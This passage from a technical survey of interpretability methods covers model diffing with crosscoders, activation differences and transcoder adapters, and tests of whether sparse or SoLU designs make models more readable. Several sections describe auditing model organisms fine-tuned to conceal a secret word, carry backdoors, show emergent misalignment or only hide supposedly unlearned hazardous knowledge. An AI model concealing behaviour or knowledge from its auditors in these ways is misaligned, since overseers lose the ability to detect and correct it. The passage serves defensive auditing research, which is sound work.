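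Scores differed widely between variants with the same behaviour. Trained explainers identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% in the variants with realistic preference training. The researchers also made 96 distilled models by training one architecture on replies from a variant of the other. In models distilled from the trained variants, the explainers' average was 16.3%. Results from steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens also varied widely with the training method.

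The ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the interpretability method and the architecture, so there is no simple way to correct for the training method. Mixing unrelated text into the training data clearly lowered the explainers' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. For the submarine behaviour, replacing the training data with synthetic data lowered scores even though the behaviour was equally strong.

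Retraining with the same recipe does not reveal this variation. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake variants with the data in three different orders, the scores hardly changed. The interpretability methods generally did poorly on the cake behaviour, which leaves less room for scores to vary, so scores for other behaviours might depend more on data order. But a researcher who trains five copies from one recipe could easily get similar scores for all five and still reach a conclusion that another recipe would overturn.

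A probe may work on a base model but fail on one chat version of it. Testing thousands more prompts would make the score for that version more precise, but would not show whether the probe fails on other chat versions. To claim that chat training in general makes the probe fail, the researcher needs several chat versions made with different data and training methods, and should count each as a single observation. Szablewski and colleagues likewise advise against treating any one model's result as meaningful by itself. They studied small models with benign behaviours, so the size of the effect may differ in larger systems.

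## Finding what fine-tuning changed inside the model

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that nobody thought to test for. A researcher can test whether a chat model represents refusal differently from its base model, but only after thinking of refusal as a possible difference. Model diffing compares the internals of two models without deciding in advance which differences to look for. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE trained on the base model, trained it further on the fine-tuned model and tracked how its features changed. Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, are now a more common tool.

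### How a crosscoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. A crosscoder has one list of feature activations and two decoders. The researcher runs the same text through both models and takes both activations at one layer. From this pair, the crosscoder computes a single activation f_j for each feature j, with most of them zero. It then rebuilds each model's activation from the same list:

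base reconstruction = Σ f_j · d_base,j + b_base

fine-tuned reconstruction = Σ f_j · d_ft,j + b_ft

where d_base,j and d_ft,j are the feature's directions in the two models and the b terms are constants. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors together while keeping few features active.

Because the two models share each f_j, a difference between them can appear only in the directions. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model, its base direction should shrink towards zero length. The relative decoder norm measures this:

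R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

The table shows three invented features.

| Feature | ‖d_base‖ | ‖d_ft‖ | R | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of rivers | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | Shared |
| Declining a request | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 | Only in the fine-tuned model |
| Forum signatures | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Only in the base model |

R compares only lengths, so a feature with R = 0.5 could still point in different directions in the two models. The cut-offs are also conventions. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction (R of about 0.17 or less).

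### False exclusive features

The original crosscoder keeps few features active by adding an L1 penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ · Σ f_j · (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_ft,j‖)

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a fixed amount a to one model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs u of it. The loss is (a − u)² + λu, which is lowest at u = a − λ/2, or at u = 0 if a is below λ/2. With λ = 2, if a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, the crosscoder reconstructs strengths of 2 and 0. R is then 0, although the true strengths would give 0.25. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of the reconstruction error.

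The second is decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a "chat-only" and a "base-only" feature. If the concept's directions have length 2 in both models, a single feature with lengths 2 and 2 incurs a penalty of 4λ when f = 1. A pair of features, one with lengths 2 and 0 and the other with lengths 0 and 2, incurs the same penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the single feature, and the crosscoder may learn the pair instead.

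To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations. They found the multiple β of the feature's contribution, f · d_ft, that best fits the activations h of each model:

β = Σ f · (d_ft · h) / Σ f² ‖d_ft‖²

where the sums run over tokens. The ratio ν = β_base / β_ft is near 0 if the base model lacks the feature and near 1 if both models have it equally. They also computed the ratio separately for two parts of the activations. A high ratio in the reconstruction errors points to shrinkage, while a high ratio in the reconstructions points to decoupling, because other features have supplied the content.

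They applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26. Judged by decoder norm, 3,176 of the L1 crosscoder's features were chat-only. Most of these failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the errors and below 0.5 for the reconstructions. Some chat-only features had a cosine similarity of 1 with a base-only feature, as expected from decoupling.

To fix this, the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a feature's direction, and splitting a shared concept now uses two of the limited active features instead of one. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled fewer features chat-only, but most of them passed. Its 3,176 highest-ranked features included more genuine ones than the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder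 at every threshold.

They also checked whether the features affected the output. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Near the start of a reply (tokens 2 to 10), adding the more exclusive half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more exclusive reduced the divergence no more than the other half did.

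Even the better crosscoder captured only some of what fine-tuning changed. Using all its features reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of a reply but by only 59% over the full reply. Over full replies, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured. The experiment also used the chat model's own layers after layer 13, so these percentages exclude any changes fine-tuning made there.

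Many of the chat-only features were easy to interpret. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" (57.1) and much less to "When are people scared?" (15.7), so it seems to detect questions about the model itself. Others responded to false statements by the user or to different grounds for refusal. However, 40% were active mainly on chat template tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on only those tokens reduced the divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the features.

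### Narrow changes and unrelated models

A crosscoder can also miss real differences. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues observed that features exclusive to one model tend to activate on a lot of text and mix several concepts. In preliminary experiments with toy models, they traced this to shared and exclusive features competing for the crosscoder's limited capacity. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so training favors it over an exclusive one.

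Competition matters most when fine-tuning has changed little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, assume that narrow fine-tuning causes weak changes on few tokens, which barely affect the reconstruction error. They therefore add a loss for the difference between the two activations, Δ = h_ft − h_base:

delta loss = ‖Δ − Σ f_j · (d_ft,j − d_base,j)‖²

They reserve 20% of the features for shared content and leave these out of the sum, so only the other 80% can account for Δ. They also generate replies to ordinary prompts with each model and run all the replies through both models, which gives them more text on which the models differ.

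They tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have one odd property. Some were trained to treat false facts as true or to conceal a secret word. Others had emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in other areas. One had a preference for cats that it got through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, in this case sequences of numbers.

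For each model, the researchers examined only the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model, as ranked by relative decoder norm. In a misaligned model, one feature responded to sexual role-play, manipulation and risky finance. In the cat-loving model, one responded to cats together with points, levels and scores. Adding or subtracting the features' directions changed the models' behaviour, but earlier crosscoders did not yield features with comparable effects.

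Kassem and colleagues included the original fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training when it was available, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. This matters because an auditor would seldom have that data.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models with different architectures. It assumes that each model has some features the other lacks, and reserves part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved feature can reconstruct only its own model's activations, so its R is exactly 0 or 1 by construction and is no longer evidence that the feature is exclusive to that model.

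For independent evidence, they fitted a linear map between the models' activations and used it to transfer a feature's direction to the other model. They steered both models and had a judge rate how similar the effects were. If the effects differed, the feature counted as exclusive. Reserved features got the top exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder, which supports the design. However, as with Armstrong and colleagues' maps, some features may look exclusive only because the map failed to transfer them.

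On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, crosscoders with reserved features recovered more of the exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders did, but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety audits, which is reasonable if someone then checks each candidate.

In real models, the method found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and in a DeepSeek model built on it, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS-20B. Steering with these features changed the models' answers in the expected way. A standard crosscoder comparing the same Llama and Qwen models found only a single, broad version of the Communist Party feature. Anthropic cautions that the method does not show whether developers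 trained such features in deliberately or they emerged from the data.

Feature directions are difficult to compare between unrelated models. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer models from scratch, a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one, and fitted a crosscoder at layer 3. Many features were shared according to their norms, but their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The paper concludes that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. But separately trained models need not use the same coordinates, so a concept they share could have unrelated directions. Between a base model and its fine-tuned version, a near-zero similarity would be a stronger reason to doubt that the features are shared.

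### Modelling only the change in computation

Crosscoders have to reconstruct everything in an activation, including all that fine-tuning left alone. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model only the change in the MLPs. They start with the fine-tuned model and replace the MLP at every layer with

base MLP(x) + T(x)

where x is the input to the MLP and T is a small network with few active features, the adapter. They train only the adapters, so that the combined model matches the fine-tuned model's activations and output. Every adapter feature therefore describes some part of the change, and no decoder norm is needed to sort exclusive features from shared ones.

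The main experiments compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it trained to write out long reasoning. The error in the table is the share of tokens where a model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same with adapters, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
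| The same with adapters, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| The same with the MLPs retrained instead | 8.5% |

The adapters needed far fewer active features than networks that imitate a whole MLP, which typically use 20 to 200. This suggests that the change made by fine-tuning is much simpler than the computation it modifies.

Hu and colleagues then used a language model to sort the features. About 48% looked like general language features, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 9% related directly to reasoning. The researchers traced the model's tendency to write "wait" and reconsider to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these from the adapters shortened replies by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The tendency also depended largely on computation already present in the base model.

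Adapters do not describe changes to attention, because the combined model keeps the fine-tuned model's attention. Here, combining that attention with the base model's MLPs produced little sign of reasoning, so the MLP changes mattered. For another behaviour, the important change could be in attention. An adapter feature shows where the MLP's output changed, but not whether the MLP computes something new or produces an old output in a slightly rotated direction.

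### Methods without a joint dictionary

A simpler approach is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. *SAE on activation differences* trains an ordinary SAE on the result. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do not train a dictionary at all. They ran a base model and a fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

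δ = average of (h_ft − h_base)

δ often revealed the fine-tuning's subject, even though the text was unrelated to it. The researchers read δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that repeats words, so that the model tends to name what the vector represents. They also steered the fine-tuned model with δ. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words read from δ included "Culinary", and steering made the model write about cake recipes in reply to an unrelated request.

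They gave these results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. This agent and a second one could both send prompts to the base and fine-tuned models, but the second agent did not get the results.

| Agent | Broad objective found | Specific details found |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
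| Without them, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is based on a lenient standard. For a model with false beliefs about baking, naming the subject counted as finding the broad objective. The agent recovered specific details for less than a third of the models. Still, it did much better than the agent without activation differences, even though that agent had ten times as many prompts.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, which avoids the need for fitted directions. Because each neuron has a fixed position in the network, the method needs no matching step and no dictionary, which could vary with the random seed. They applied it to models with emergent misalignment, subliminal learning or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours and showed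 that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining.

They also examined public models that had been made to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Unlearning that generalised appeared to work somewhat like a backdoor. Results like these are useful to auditors, who could not tell from a low score on questions about the hazardous material whether the knowledge was hidden or removed.

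### Why narrow test models are easy

Most of these audits used models fine-tuned on a single subject, which may make the methods look better than they are. If every training example concerns baking, a constant push towards baking reduces the loss on all of them, and the model can apply that push to any text.

The activation-difference study tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along δ with the base model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested, so the push had been helping there. On ordinary text, loss fell in two of the three, as expected if the push was a form of overfitting.

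Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the signal. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, where 2 means roughly identifying the subject. Mixing also weakened some of the false beliefs, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so the signal may have weakened partly because the model had learned less. But broad chat training also left little or no readable trace. The 91% therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning, and even there results can vary with the training recipe, as Szablewski and colleagues found.

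The same objection applies to Delta-Crosscoder, which matched the activation-difference method on similar test models. It applies less to the BatchTopK crosscoder and the transcoder adapters, whose main tests used ordinary chat and reasoning models. But those models had no known hidden behaviour to find, so the tests could not measure an auditor's success rate.

### One layer or all of them

Most of the evidence comes from the middle of the network.

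| Method | Layers in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 13 of 26 |
| Delta-Crosscoder | One middle layer per model |
| Crosscoder with reserved features | Middle layers |
| Crosscoder for mixture-of-experts models | 3 of 5 |
| Activation differences | The middle layer |
| Transcoder adapters | All 28 or all 64 |
| Neuron comparison | Each neuron compared individually |

Several of these studies chose middle layers because earlier work had found the richest representations there. The activation-difference study varied the token position but kept the layer fixed in its main tests. Minder and colleagues say their crosscoder results don't support definitive claims about other layers.

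The choice of layer could well affect what an auditor finds. The difference between two residual streams at layer 13 is the sum of the differences added up to that layer, so it doesn't include anything fine-tuning changed in layers 14 to 26. Earlier research cited by these papers found the largest changes in the upper layers. An auditor who finds no suspicious feature at the middle layer should repeat the search closer to the output.

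The transcoder adapters cover every layer. Hu and colleagues also tried putting adapters into only the first few layers, the last few or a single layer of the reasoning model, and each time the output changed less than when they used adapters in every layer. So the adapters seem to approximate their own layers fairly well, without depending on later ones to correct their errors.

### Is the feature active in the base model?

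Before claiming that fine-tuning created a feature, a researcher should run the base model on the same text and check whether the feature is active there too. A crosscoder's f_j cannot be used for this check because it depends on both models' activations. The ratio ν can be used because it is calculated from each model's component along the feature's direction, measured separately. If the average component, weighted by f_j, is 10 in the fine-tuned model and 8 in the base model, ν is 0.8, and the base model already had most of the feature. If the base model's average is 0.5 instead, ν is 0.05, and the feature is nearly absent from the base model along that direction.

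The feature could still be present in the base model along another direction. Assuming equal strength, the rotations of 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured would leave ν at 0.82 or higher, so a value near zero would require a much larger rotation. To test for such a rotation, the researcher can train a probe on the base model's activations to predict when the feature is active in the fine-tuned model. If the probe succeeds on new text, the base model probably had the information already.

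If a feature is active mainly on the chat template, the researcher should look for it in conversations formatted as plain text. A broad corpus is also worth searching for other passages where the direction is active in the base model. If there are such passages, fine-tuning may not have created the feature, only changed when the model uses it. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot tell these two cases apart.

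Kassem and colleagues also test causation by steering the base model with the feature's direction. If moderate steering produces the behaviour, the base model could already generate it under the right conditions. They cite earlier evidence that directions controlling emergent misalignment exist before fine-tuning but become reliably active only afterwards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used SAEs to study emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code and other data. If a feature for a malicious persona was already in the base model, an auditor should report that fine-tuning made the model use it in ordinary conversations, and should look for the training examples that caused this.

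## Testing whether a design change makes a model more interpretable

To test whether a new architecture is easier to interpret than another, researchers draw a random sample of neurons from a model of each kind, score both samples with the same procedure and compare the averages. They compare averages because two models trained from scratch, unlike a base model and its fine-tuned version, have no matching neurons to compare one by one.

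### What to hold equal

A design change can make a model readable simply by making it worse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, give the extreme case of replacing a network with a linear regression, which is easy to understand but predicts poorly. A useful comparison therefore holds something equal between the new model and its baseline:

- size, the number of parameters or neurons;
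- data, the amount and order of the training text;
- compute, the arithmetic needed to train or run the model;
- loss, the error in predicting new text.

A new design can seldom match the old one in size, loss, data and compute all at once. If it predicts worse at equal size, the researcher can enlarge it to reach equal loss, but then the sizes differ. Training it for longer could also close the gap, but then the data and compute differ.

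The length of training can also affect interpretability directly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out one task. Training on more text lowered the models' loss but generally made the circuits larger. A model might therefore look more interpretable only because it was trained on less text.

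### A sparse model and three dense baselines

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small language models that make several of these comparisons possible. All have five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They learned from the same short children's stories, in the same order, for the same number of steps. Only the MLPs differ:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

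Each layer has 256 × M neurons, with M between 1 and 64. TopK keeps the K largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. The dense models skip this step.

The main sparse model has M = 32 and K = 8, so only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer are active at any token. The researchers chose it because it was the sparsest model with few dead neurons (3.5%), which almost never fire. They did not choose it for its explanation score, so the selection did not inflate that score.

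They sampled 100 neurons from this model and 100 from each of three dense models. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its top-activating passages, then took a detection test in which it predicted which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did. The score is accuracy, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval | Equal to the sparse model in |
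|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse (M = 32, K = 8) | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 | |
| Dense (M = 4) | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 | Loss |
| Dense (M = 32) | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 | Width |
| Dense (M = 1) | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 | Neither |

The equal-loss baseline rules out the possibility that the sparse model's neurons are readable only because the model has learned less. But this baseline has an eighth as many neurons as the sparse model, so each may have to encode more. The equal-width baseline rules out neuron count as the explanation, because it has as many neurons as the sparse model and scores only 0.667.

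The equal-width model predicts text better than the sparse one, which could lower its score if better models had more complicated neurons. But among the three dense models, scores tend to rise as the models get wider and better at prediction, so better prediction does not seem to make neurons harder to describe. Sparsity is therefore the most likely cause of the gap in scores between the equal-width and sparse models.

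The size of the improvement depends on the comparison model and on whether scores are measured from zero or from chance. Korznikov and colleagues report a 43% gain over the equal-loss model. The sparse model's margin above the chance level of 0.5 is 3.5 times the equal-loss model's margin and 2.2 times the equal-width model's.

A comparison at equal compute is missing, but the 35 models include a suitable baseline. The sparse MLP must calculate all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight, but it then needs only eight columns of the output matrix. If the software skips the zeros, this takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token in each layer, the same as a dense MLP with 4,096 neurons (M = 16). That model's score would probably be between 0.605 and 0.667, so it is unlikely to change the conclusion.

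The test may favour sparse neurons, however, because they are active on only one token in a thousand on average, whereas dense neurons can also be weakly active on many unrelated passages. One could measure this effect by counting a dense neuron as active only on its strongest 0.1% of tokens. Even if the gap then closed, the sparse design would have an advantage, because its weak activations are exactly zero and can't affect the output.

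An untrained sparse network would be another useful control. Heap and colleagues got respectable explanation scores from SAEs on randomised transformers, so a randomised sparse MLP might also score well above 0.5. The confidence intervals don't address this possibility. They also cover only the choice of neurons, not variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each design once.

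Sparsity cost these models little in prediction. Across the 35 models, the loss approximately followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, which making the MLP about 2.3 times wider would offset. But 22.9% of neurons were dead at M = 64 and K = 8. The formula also comes from tiny models trained on children's stories, and much larger models may not follow it.

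Researchers can also use the sparse model to test interpretability tools, because they know the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one MLP, with as many features as the MLP had neurons and as many active at once. They matched each neuron's output vector to the most similar SAE direction, and the average cosine similarity was only 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. Comparing two designs through SAE features could therefore miss readable neurons and understate the difference between the designs.

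### Whether the change hides information

An earlier experiment at Anthropic matched its models more closely but raised a different problem. Elhage and colleagues replaced the activation function in the MLPs with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large activations suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). An evenly spread vector such as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This encourages the network to give a concept its own neuron instead of spreading it over many.

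SoLU alone made the models perform like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller. This penalty disappeared when a normalisation step (LayerNorm) was added after SoLU. At every size tested, the resulting model performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its own size, and training was less than 1% slower. The two designs therefore matched closely in size, data, compute and loss.

Some of the authors then rated neurons without knowing which model each one came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A neuron passed if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The raters judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, with one ordinary model and one SoLU model at each of five depths (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers).

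| Model size | Ordinary models | SoLU models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the largest models is about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't recognise in two minutes. SoLU may also work less well in very deep models.

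The LayerNorm caused part of the gain. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the other two. Without this third model, the researchers would have attributed the entire gain to the activation function.

The measured gain also depended on the raters' standards. Two raters passed about 40% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons, while the third and strictest passed 20% and 60%. Blinding prevented the raters from favouring SoLU, but the gain was twice as large for the third rater.

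These ratings compare models of different sizes and don't show which layers within a model improved. In informal exploration, the early layers seemed to benefit most. The researchers had made almost no progress in understanding early neurons in ordinary models, but they easily understood many in SoLU models, including some that respond to the word "die" in German but not in English.

The LayerNorm is also the main reason for doubt. It rescales whatever SoLU has shrunk, so a concept spread over many neurons can leave SoLU as tiny activations and then become large again. The raters looked at activations before the LayerNorm, where such concepts are nearly invisible.

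To check for this, one author sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the loss results, since performance recovered only when the network could use small activations again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the hidden concepts were essential to the model and perhaps harder to study than before.

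They later warned that their rating method is probably a poor guide for architecture experiments, since a design can score well on the strongest activations by moving other meanings into weak ones. One safeguard is to set the weak activations to zero, as Tigges and colleagues did, and measure how much the loss rises. If it rises a lot, the strong, readable activations leave out much of what the model uses.

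### Equal loss at very different cost

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers remove connections as well as activations. Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code and, within each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

They compared these models with dense ones on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit stayed at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable pretraining loss.

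The comparison also had to hold the loss on each task equal, because a circuit can always be smaller if it does the task worse. The gap was about the same at every task loss tested.

Part of the gap probably comes from measuring a circuit's size by the number of nonzero weights connecting its parts. The circuit search removes neurons and channels but not individual weights. A circuit that keeps ten inputs and ten neurons therefore has 100 connections in a dense model, many of which may hardly matter, but only ten in a sparse model where a tenth of those weights are nonzero. Removing negligible weights from the dense circuits as well would make the comparison fairer.

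Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a small circuit can still be hard to understand. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen for their apparent simplicity, to work out what every part did. One circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's size.

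"Equal size" is ambiguous for these models because it can mean the same total number of weights or the same number of nonzero weights. When the total was fixed, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better.

The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. The 16-fold difference shows that a model can do the same work with simpler circuits, but developers with a fixed compute budget would get a far less capable model by training a sparse one instead of a dense one.

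### A retrained image model

Cammarata reports a much larger improvement in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. He and his colleagues originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained the network with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes of a kind first introduced to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable.

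He also retrained the original architecture, and its deep layers were still messy. Interpretability tools have improved since the first study, but if better tools alone explained the clean results, the retrained original should have looked clean too.

The comparison keeps size and data the same, but accuracy may differ. Since the changes help deep layers learn, the new version may well be more accurate too, in which case its neurons became more readable without making the model less capable. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and describes all of them as broadly legible. In the smaller versions, a single neuron might respond to all cars, while larger ones have separate neurons for different kinds of car.

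The 99–100% figure is less rigorous than the SoLU ratings. It is the share of neurons judged "easily interpretable", apparently by Cammarata himself. Where he gives the figure, he doesn't define that term or mention blinding. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

The rater's standard could make a real difference to the result. In the original InceptionV1, one well-known neuron responds to both cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues thought such neurons most likely group unrelated things, although they couldn't rule out a deeper similarity. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now believes that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. The same neuron would therefore pass or fail depending on whether the rater accepts "V shape" as a concept. Cammarata has made the retrained network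 available to browse, so other people could rate a mix of its neurons and the original's without knowing which network each came from.

The news report also quotes critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. His figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

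The Sparse Transformer study offers some evidence that small networks do mix unrelated concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse model's MLPs, which has 8,192. Each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon", among other things. Cammarata reports that small image models learn broader concepts, but this MLP could not do so because it was trained to copy the sparse one's output, not to predict text. The experiment therefore doesn't refute his account.

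### Shares and counts

Even when two models are well matched, the result of comparing them can depend on the denominator. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a November 2026 reply to Cammarata's essay, shows this with 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons the model must keep at each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the increase that Tigges and colleagues had reported for a Qwen model.

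In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. By this measure, the largest model looks simpler. But it has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needs at each token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other dense families show the same pattern. (The last column uses the models' nominal sizes.)

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed | Increase in parameters |
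|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 100× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 23× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 4× |

The count matters more to someone who wants to explain a single prediction in full, since each neuron needed is one more thing to explain. The share shows how concentrated the computation is. Neither shows whether the remaining neurons are readable.

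The 2.9% limit is also stricter in absolute terms for larger models, because they start from a lower loss. It allows a rise of 0.087 from a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 from a loss of 2.0. Allowing every model the same absolute rise would therefore somewhat reduce the neuron count for the larger models. Larger models also predict more than smaller ones, and some of their extra neurons are presumably needed for this. Counting neurons only on tokens that both models predict equally well would bring the comparison closer to one at equal loss.

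The choice of denominator can change the result even within one model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%. They also left intact a shared expert that is always active. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too, the share kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together to decide which to keep, under the same limit on the loss, lowered it to 12%.

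Comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense ones also requires choosing which tokens to use. Neurons in an expert can look unusually selective on the tokens that reach that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of by expert, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens in advance. inneratom-ai's reply doesn't include this test for the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

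Zeros can similarly inflate the share of a weight-sparse model that counts as interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, and counted the zeros as trivially interpretable. Suppose 1,000 of a model's million weights are nonzero, and 300 of those have an explanation. Then 30% of the nonzero weights are explained, but counting the zeros raises the share to 99.93% of all weights. A dense model has almost no zeros, so it is fairer to compare the share of nonzero weights explained.

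The Sparse Transformer's advantage over its equal-loss baseline also depends on whether we compare them per neuron, per prediction or as whole models. Its average neuron is much easier to describe, and a single prediction involves only 40 active neurons across the five layers, compared with up to 5,120 in the baseline. But describing every neuron in the sparse model would take 40,960 descriptions, eight times as many as for the baseline.

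## Where the variation in interpretability scores comes from

The 95% confidence interval for the sparse model's explanation score, 0.82 to 0.91, reflects only variation from the choice of neurons. Any error bar covers only the variation from what the researcher resampled or treated as a random draw.

The table lists the sources of variation from small units to large, with hardware last because it can affect all the others.

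| Source | How to vary it | If it never varies, the result holds only for |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Resample the test passages | Those passages |
| Neurons or features | Draw another sample | Those neurons or features |
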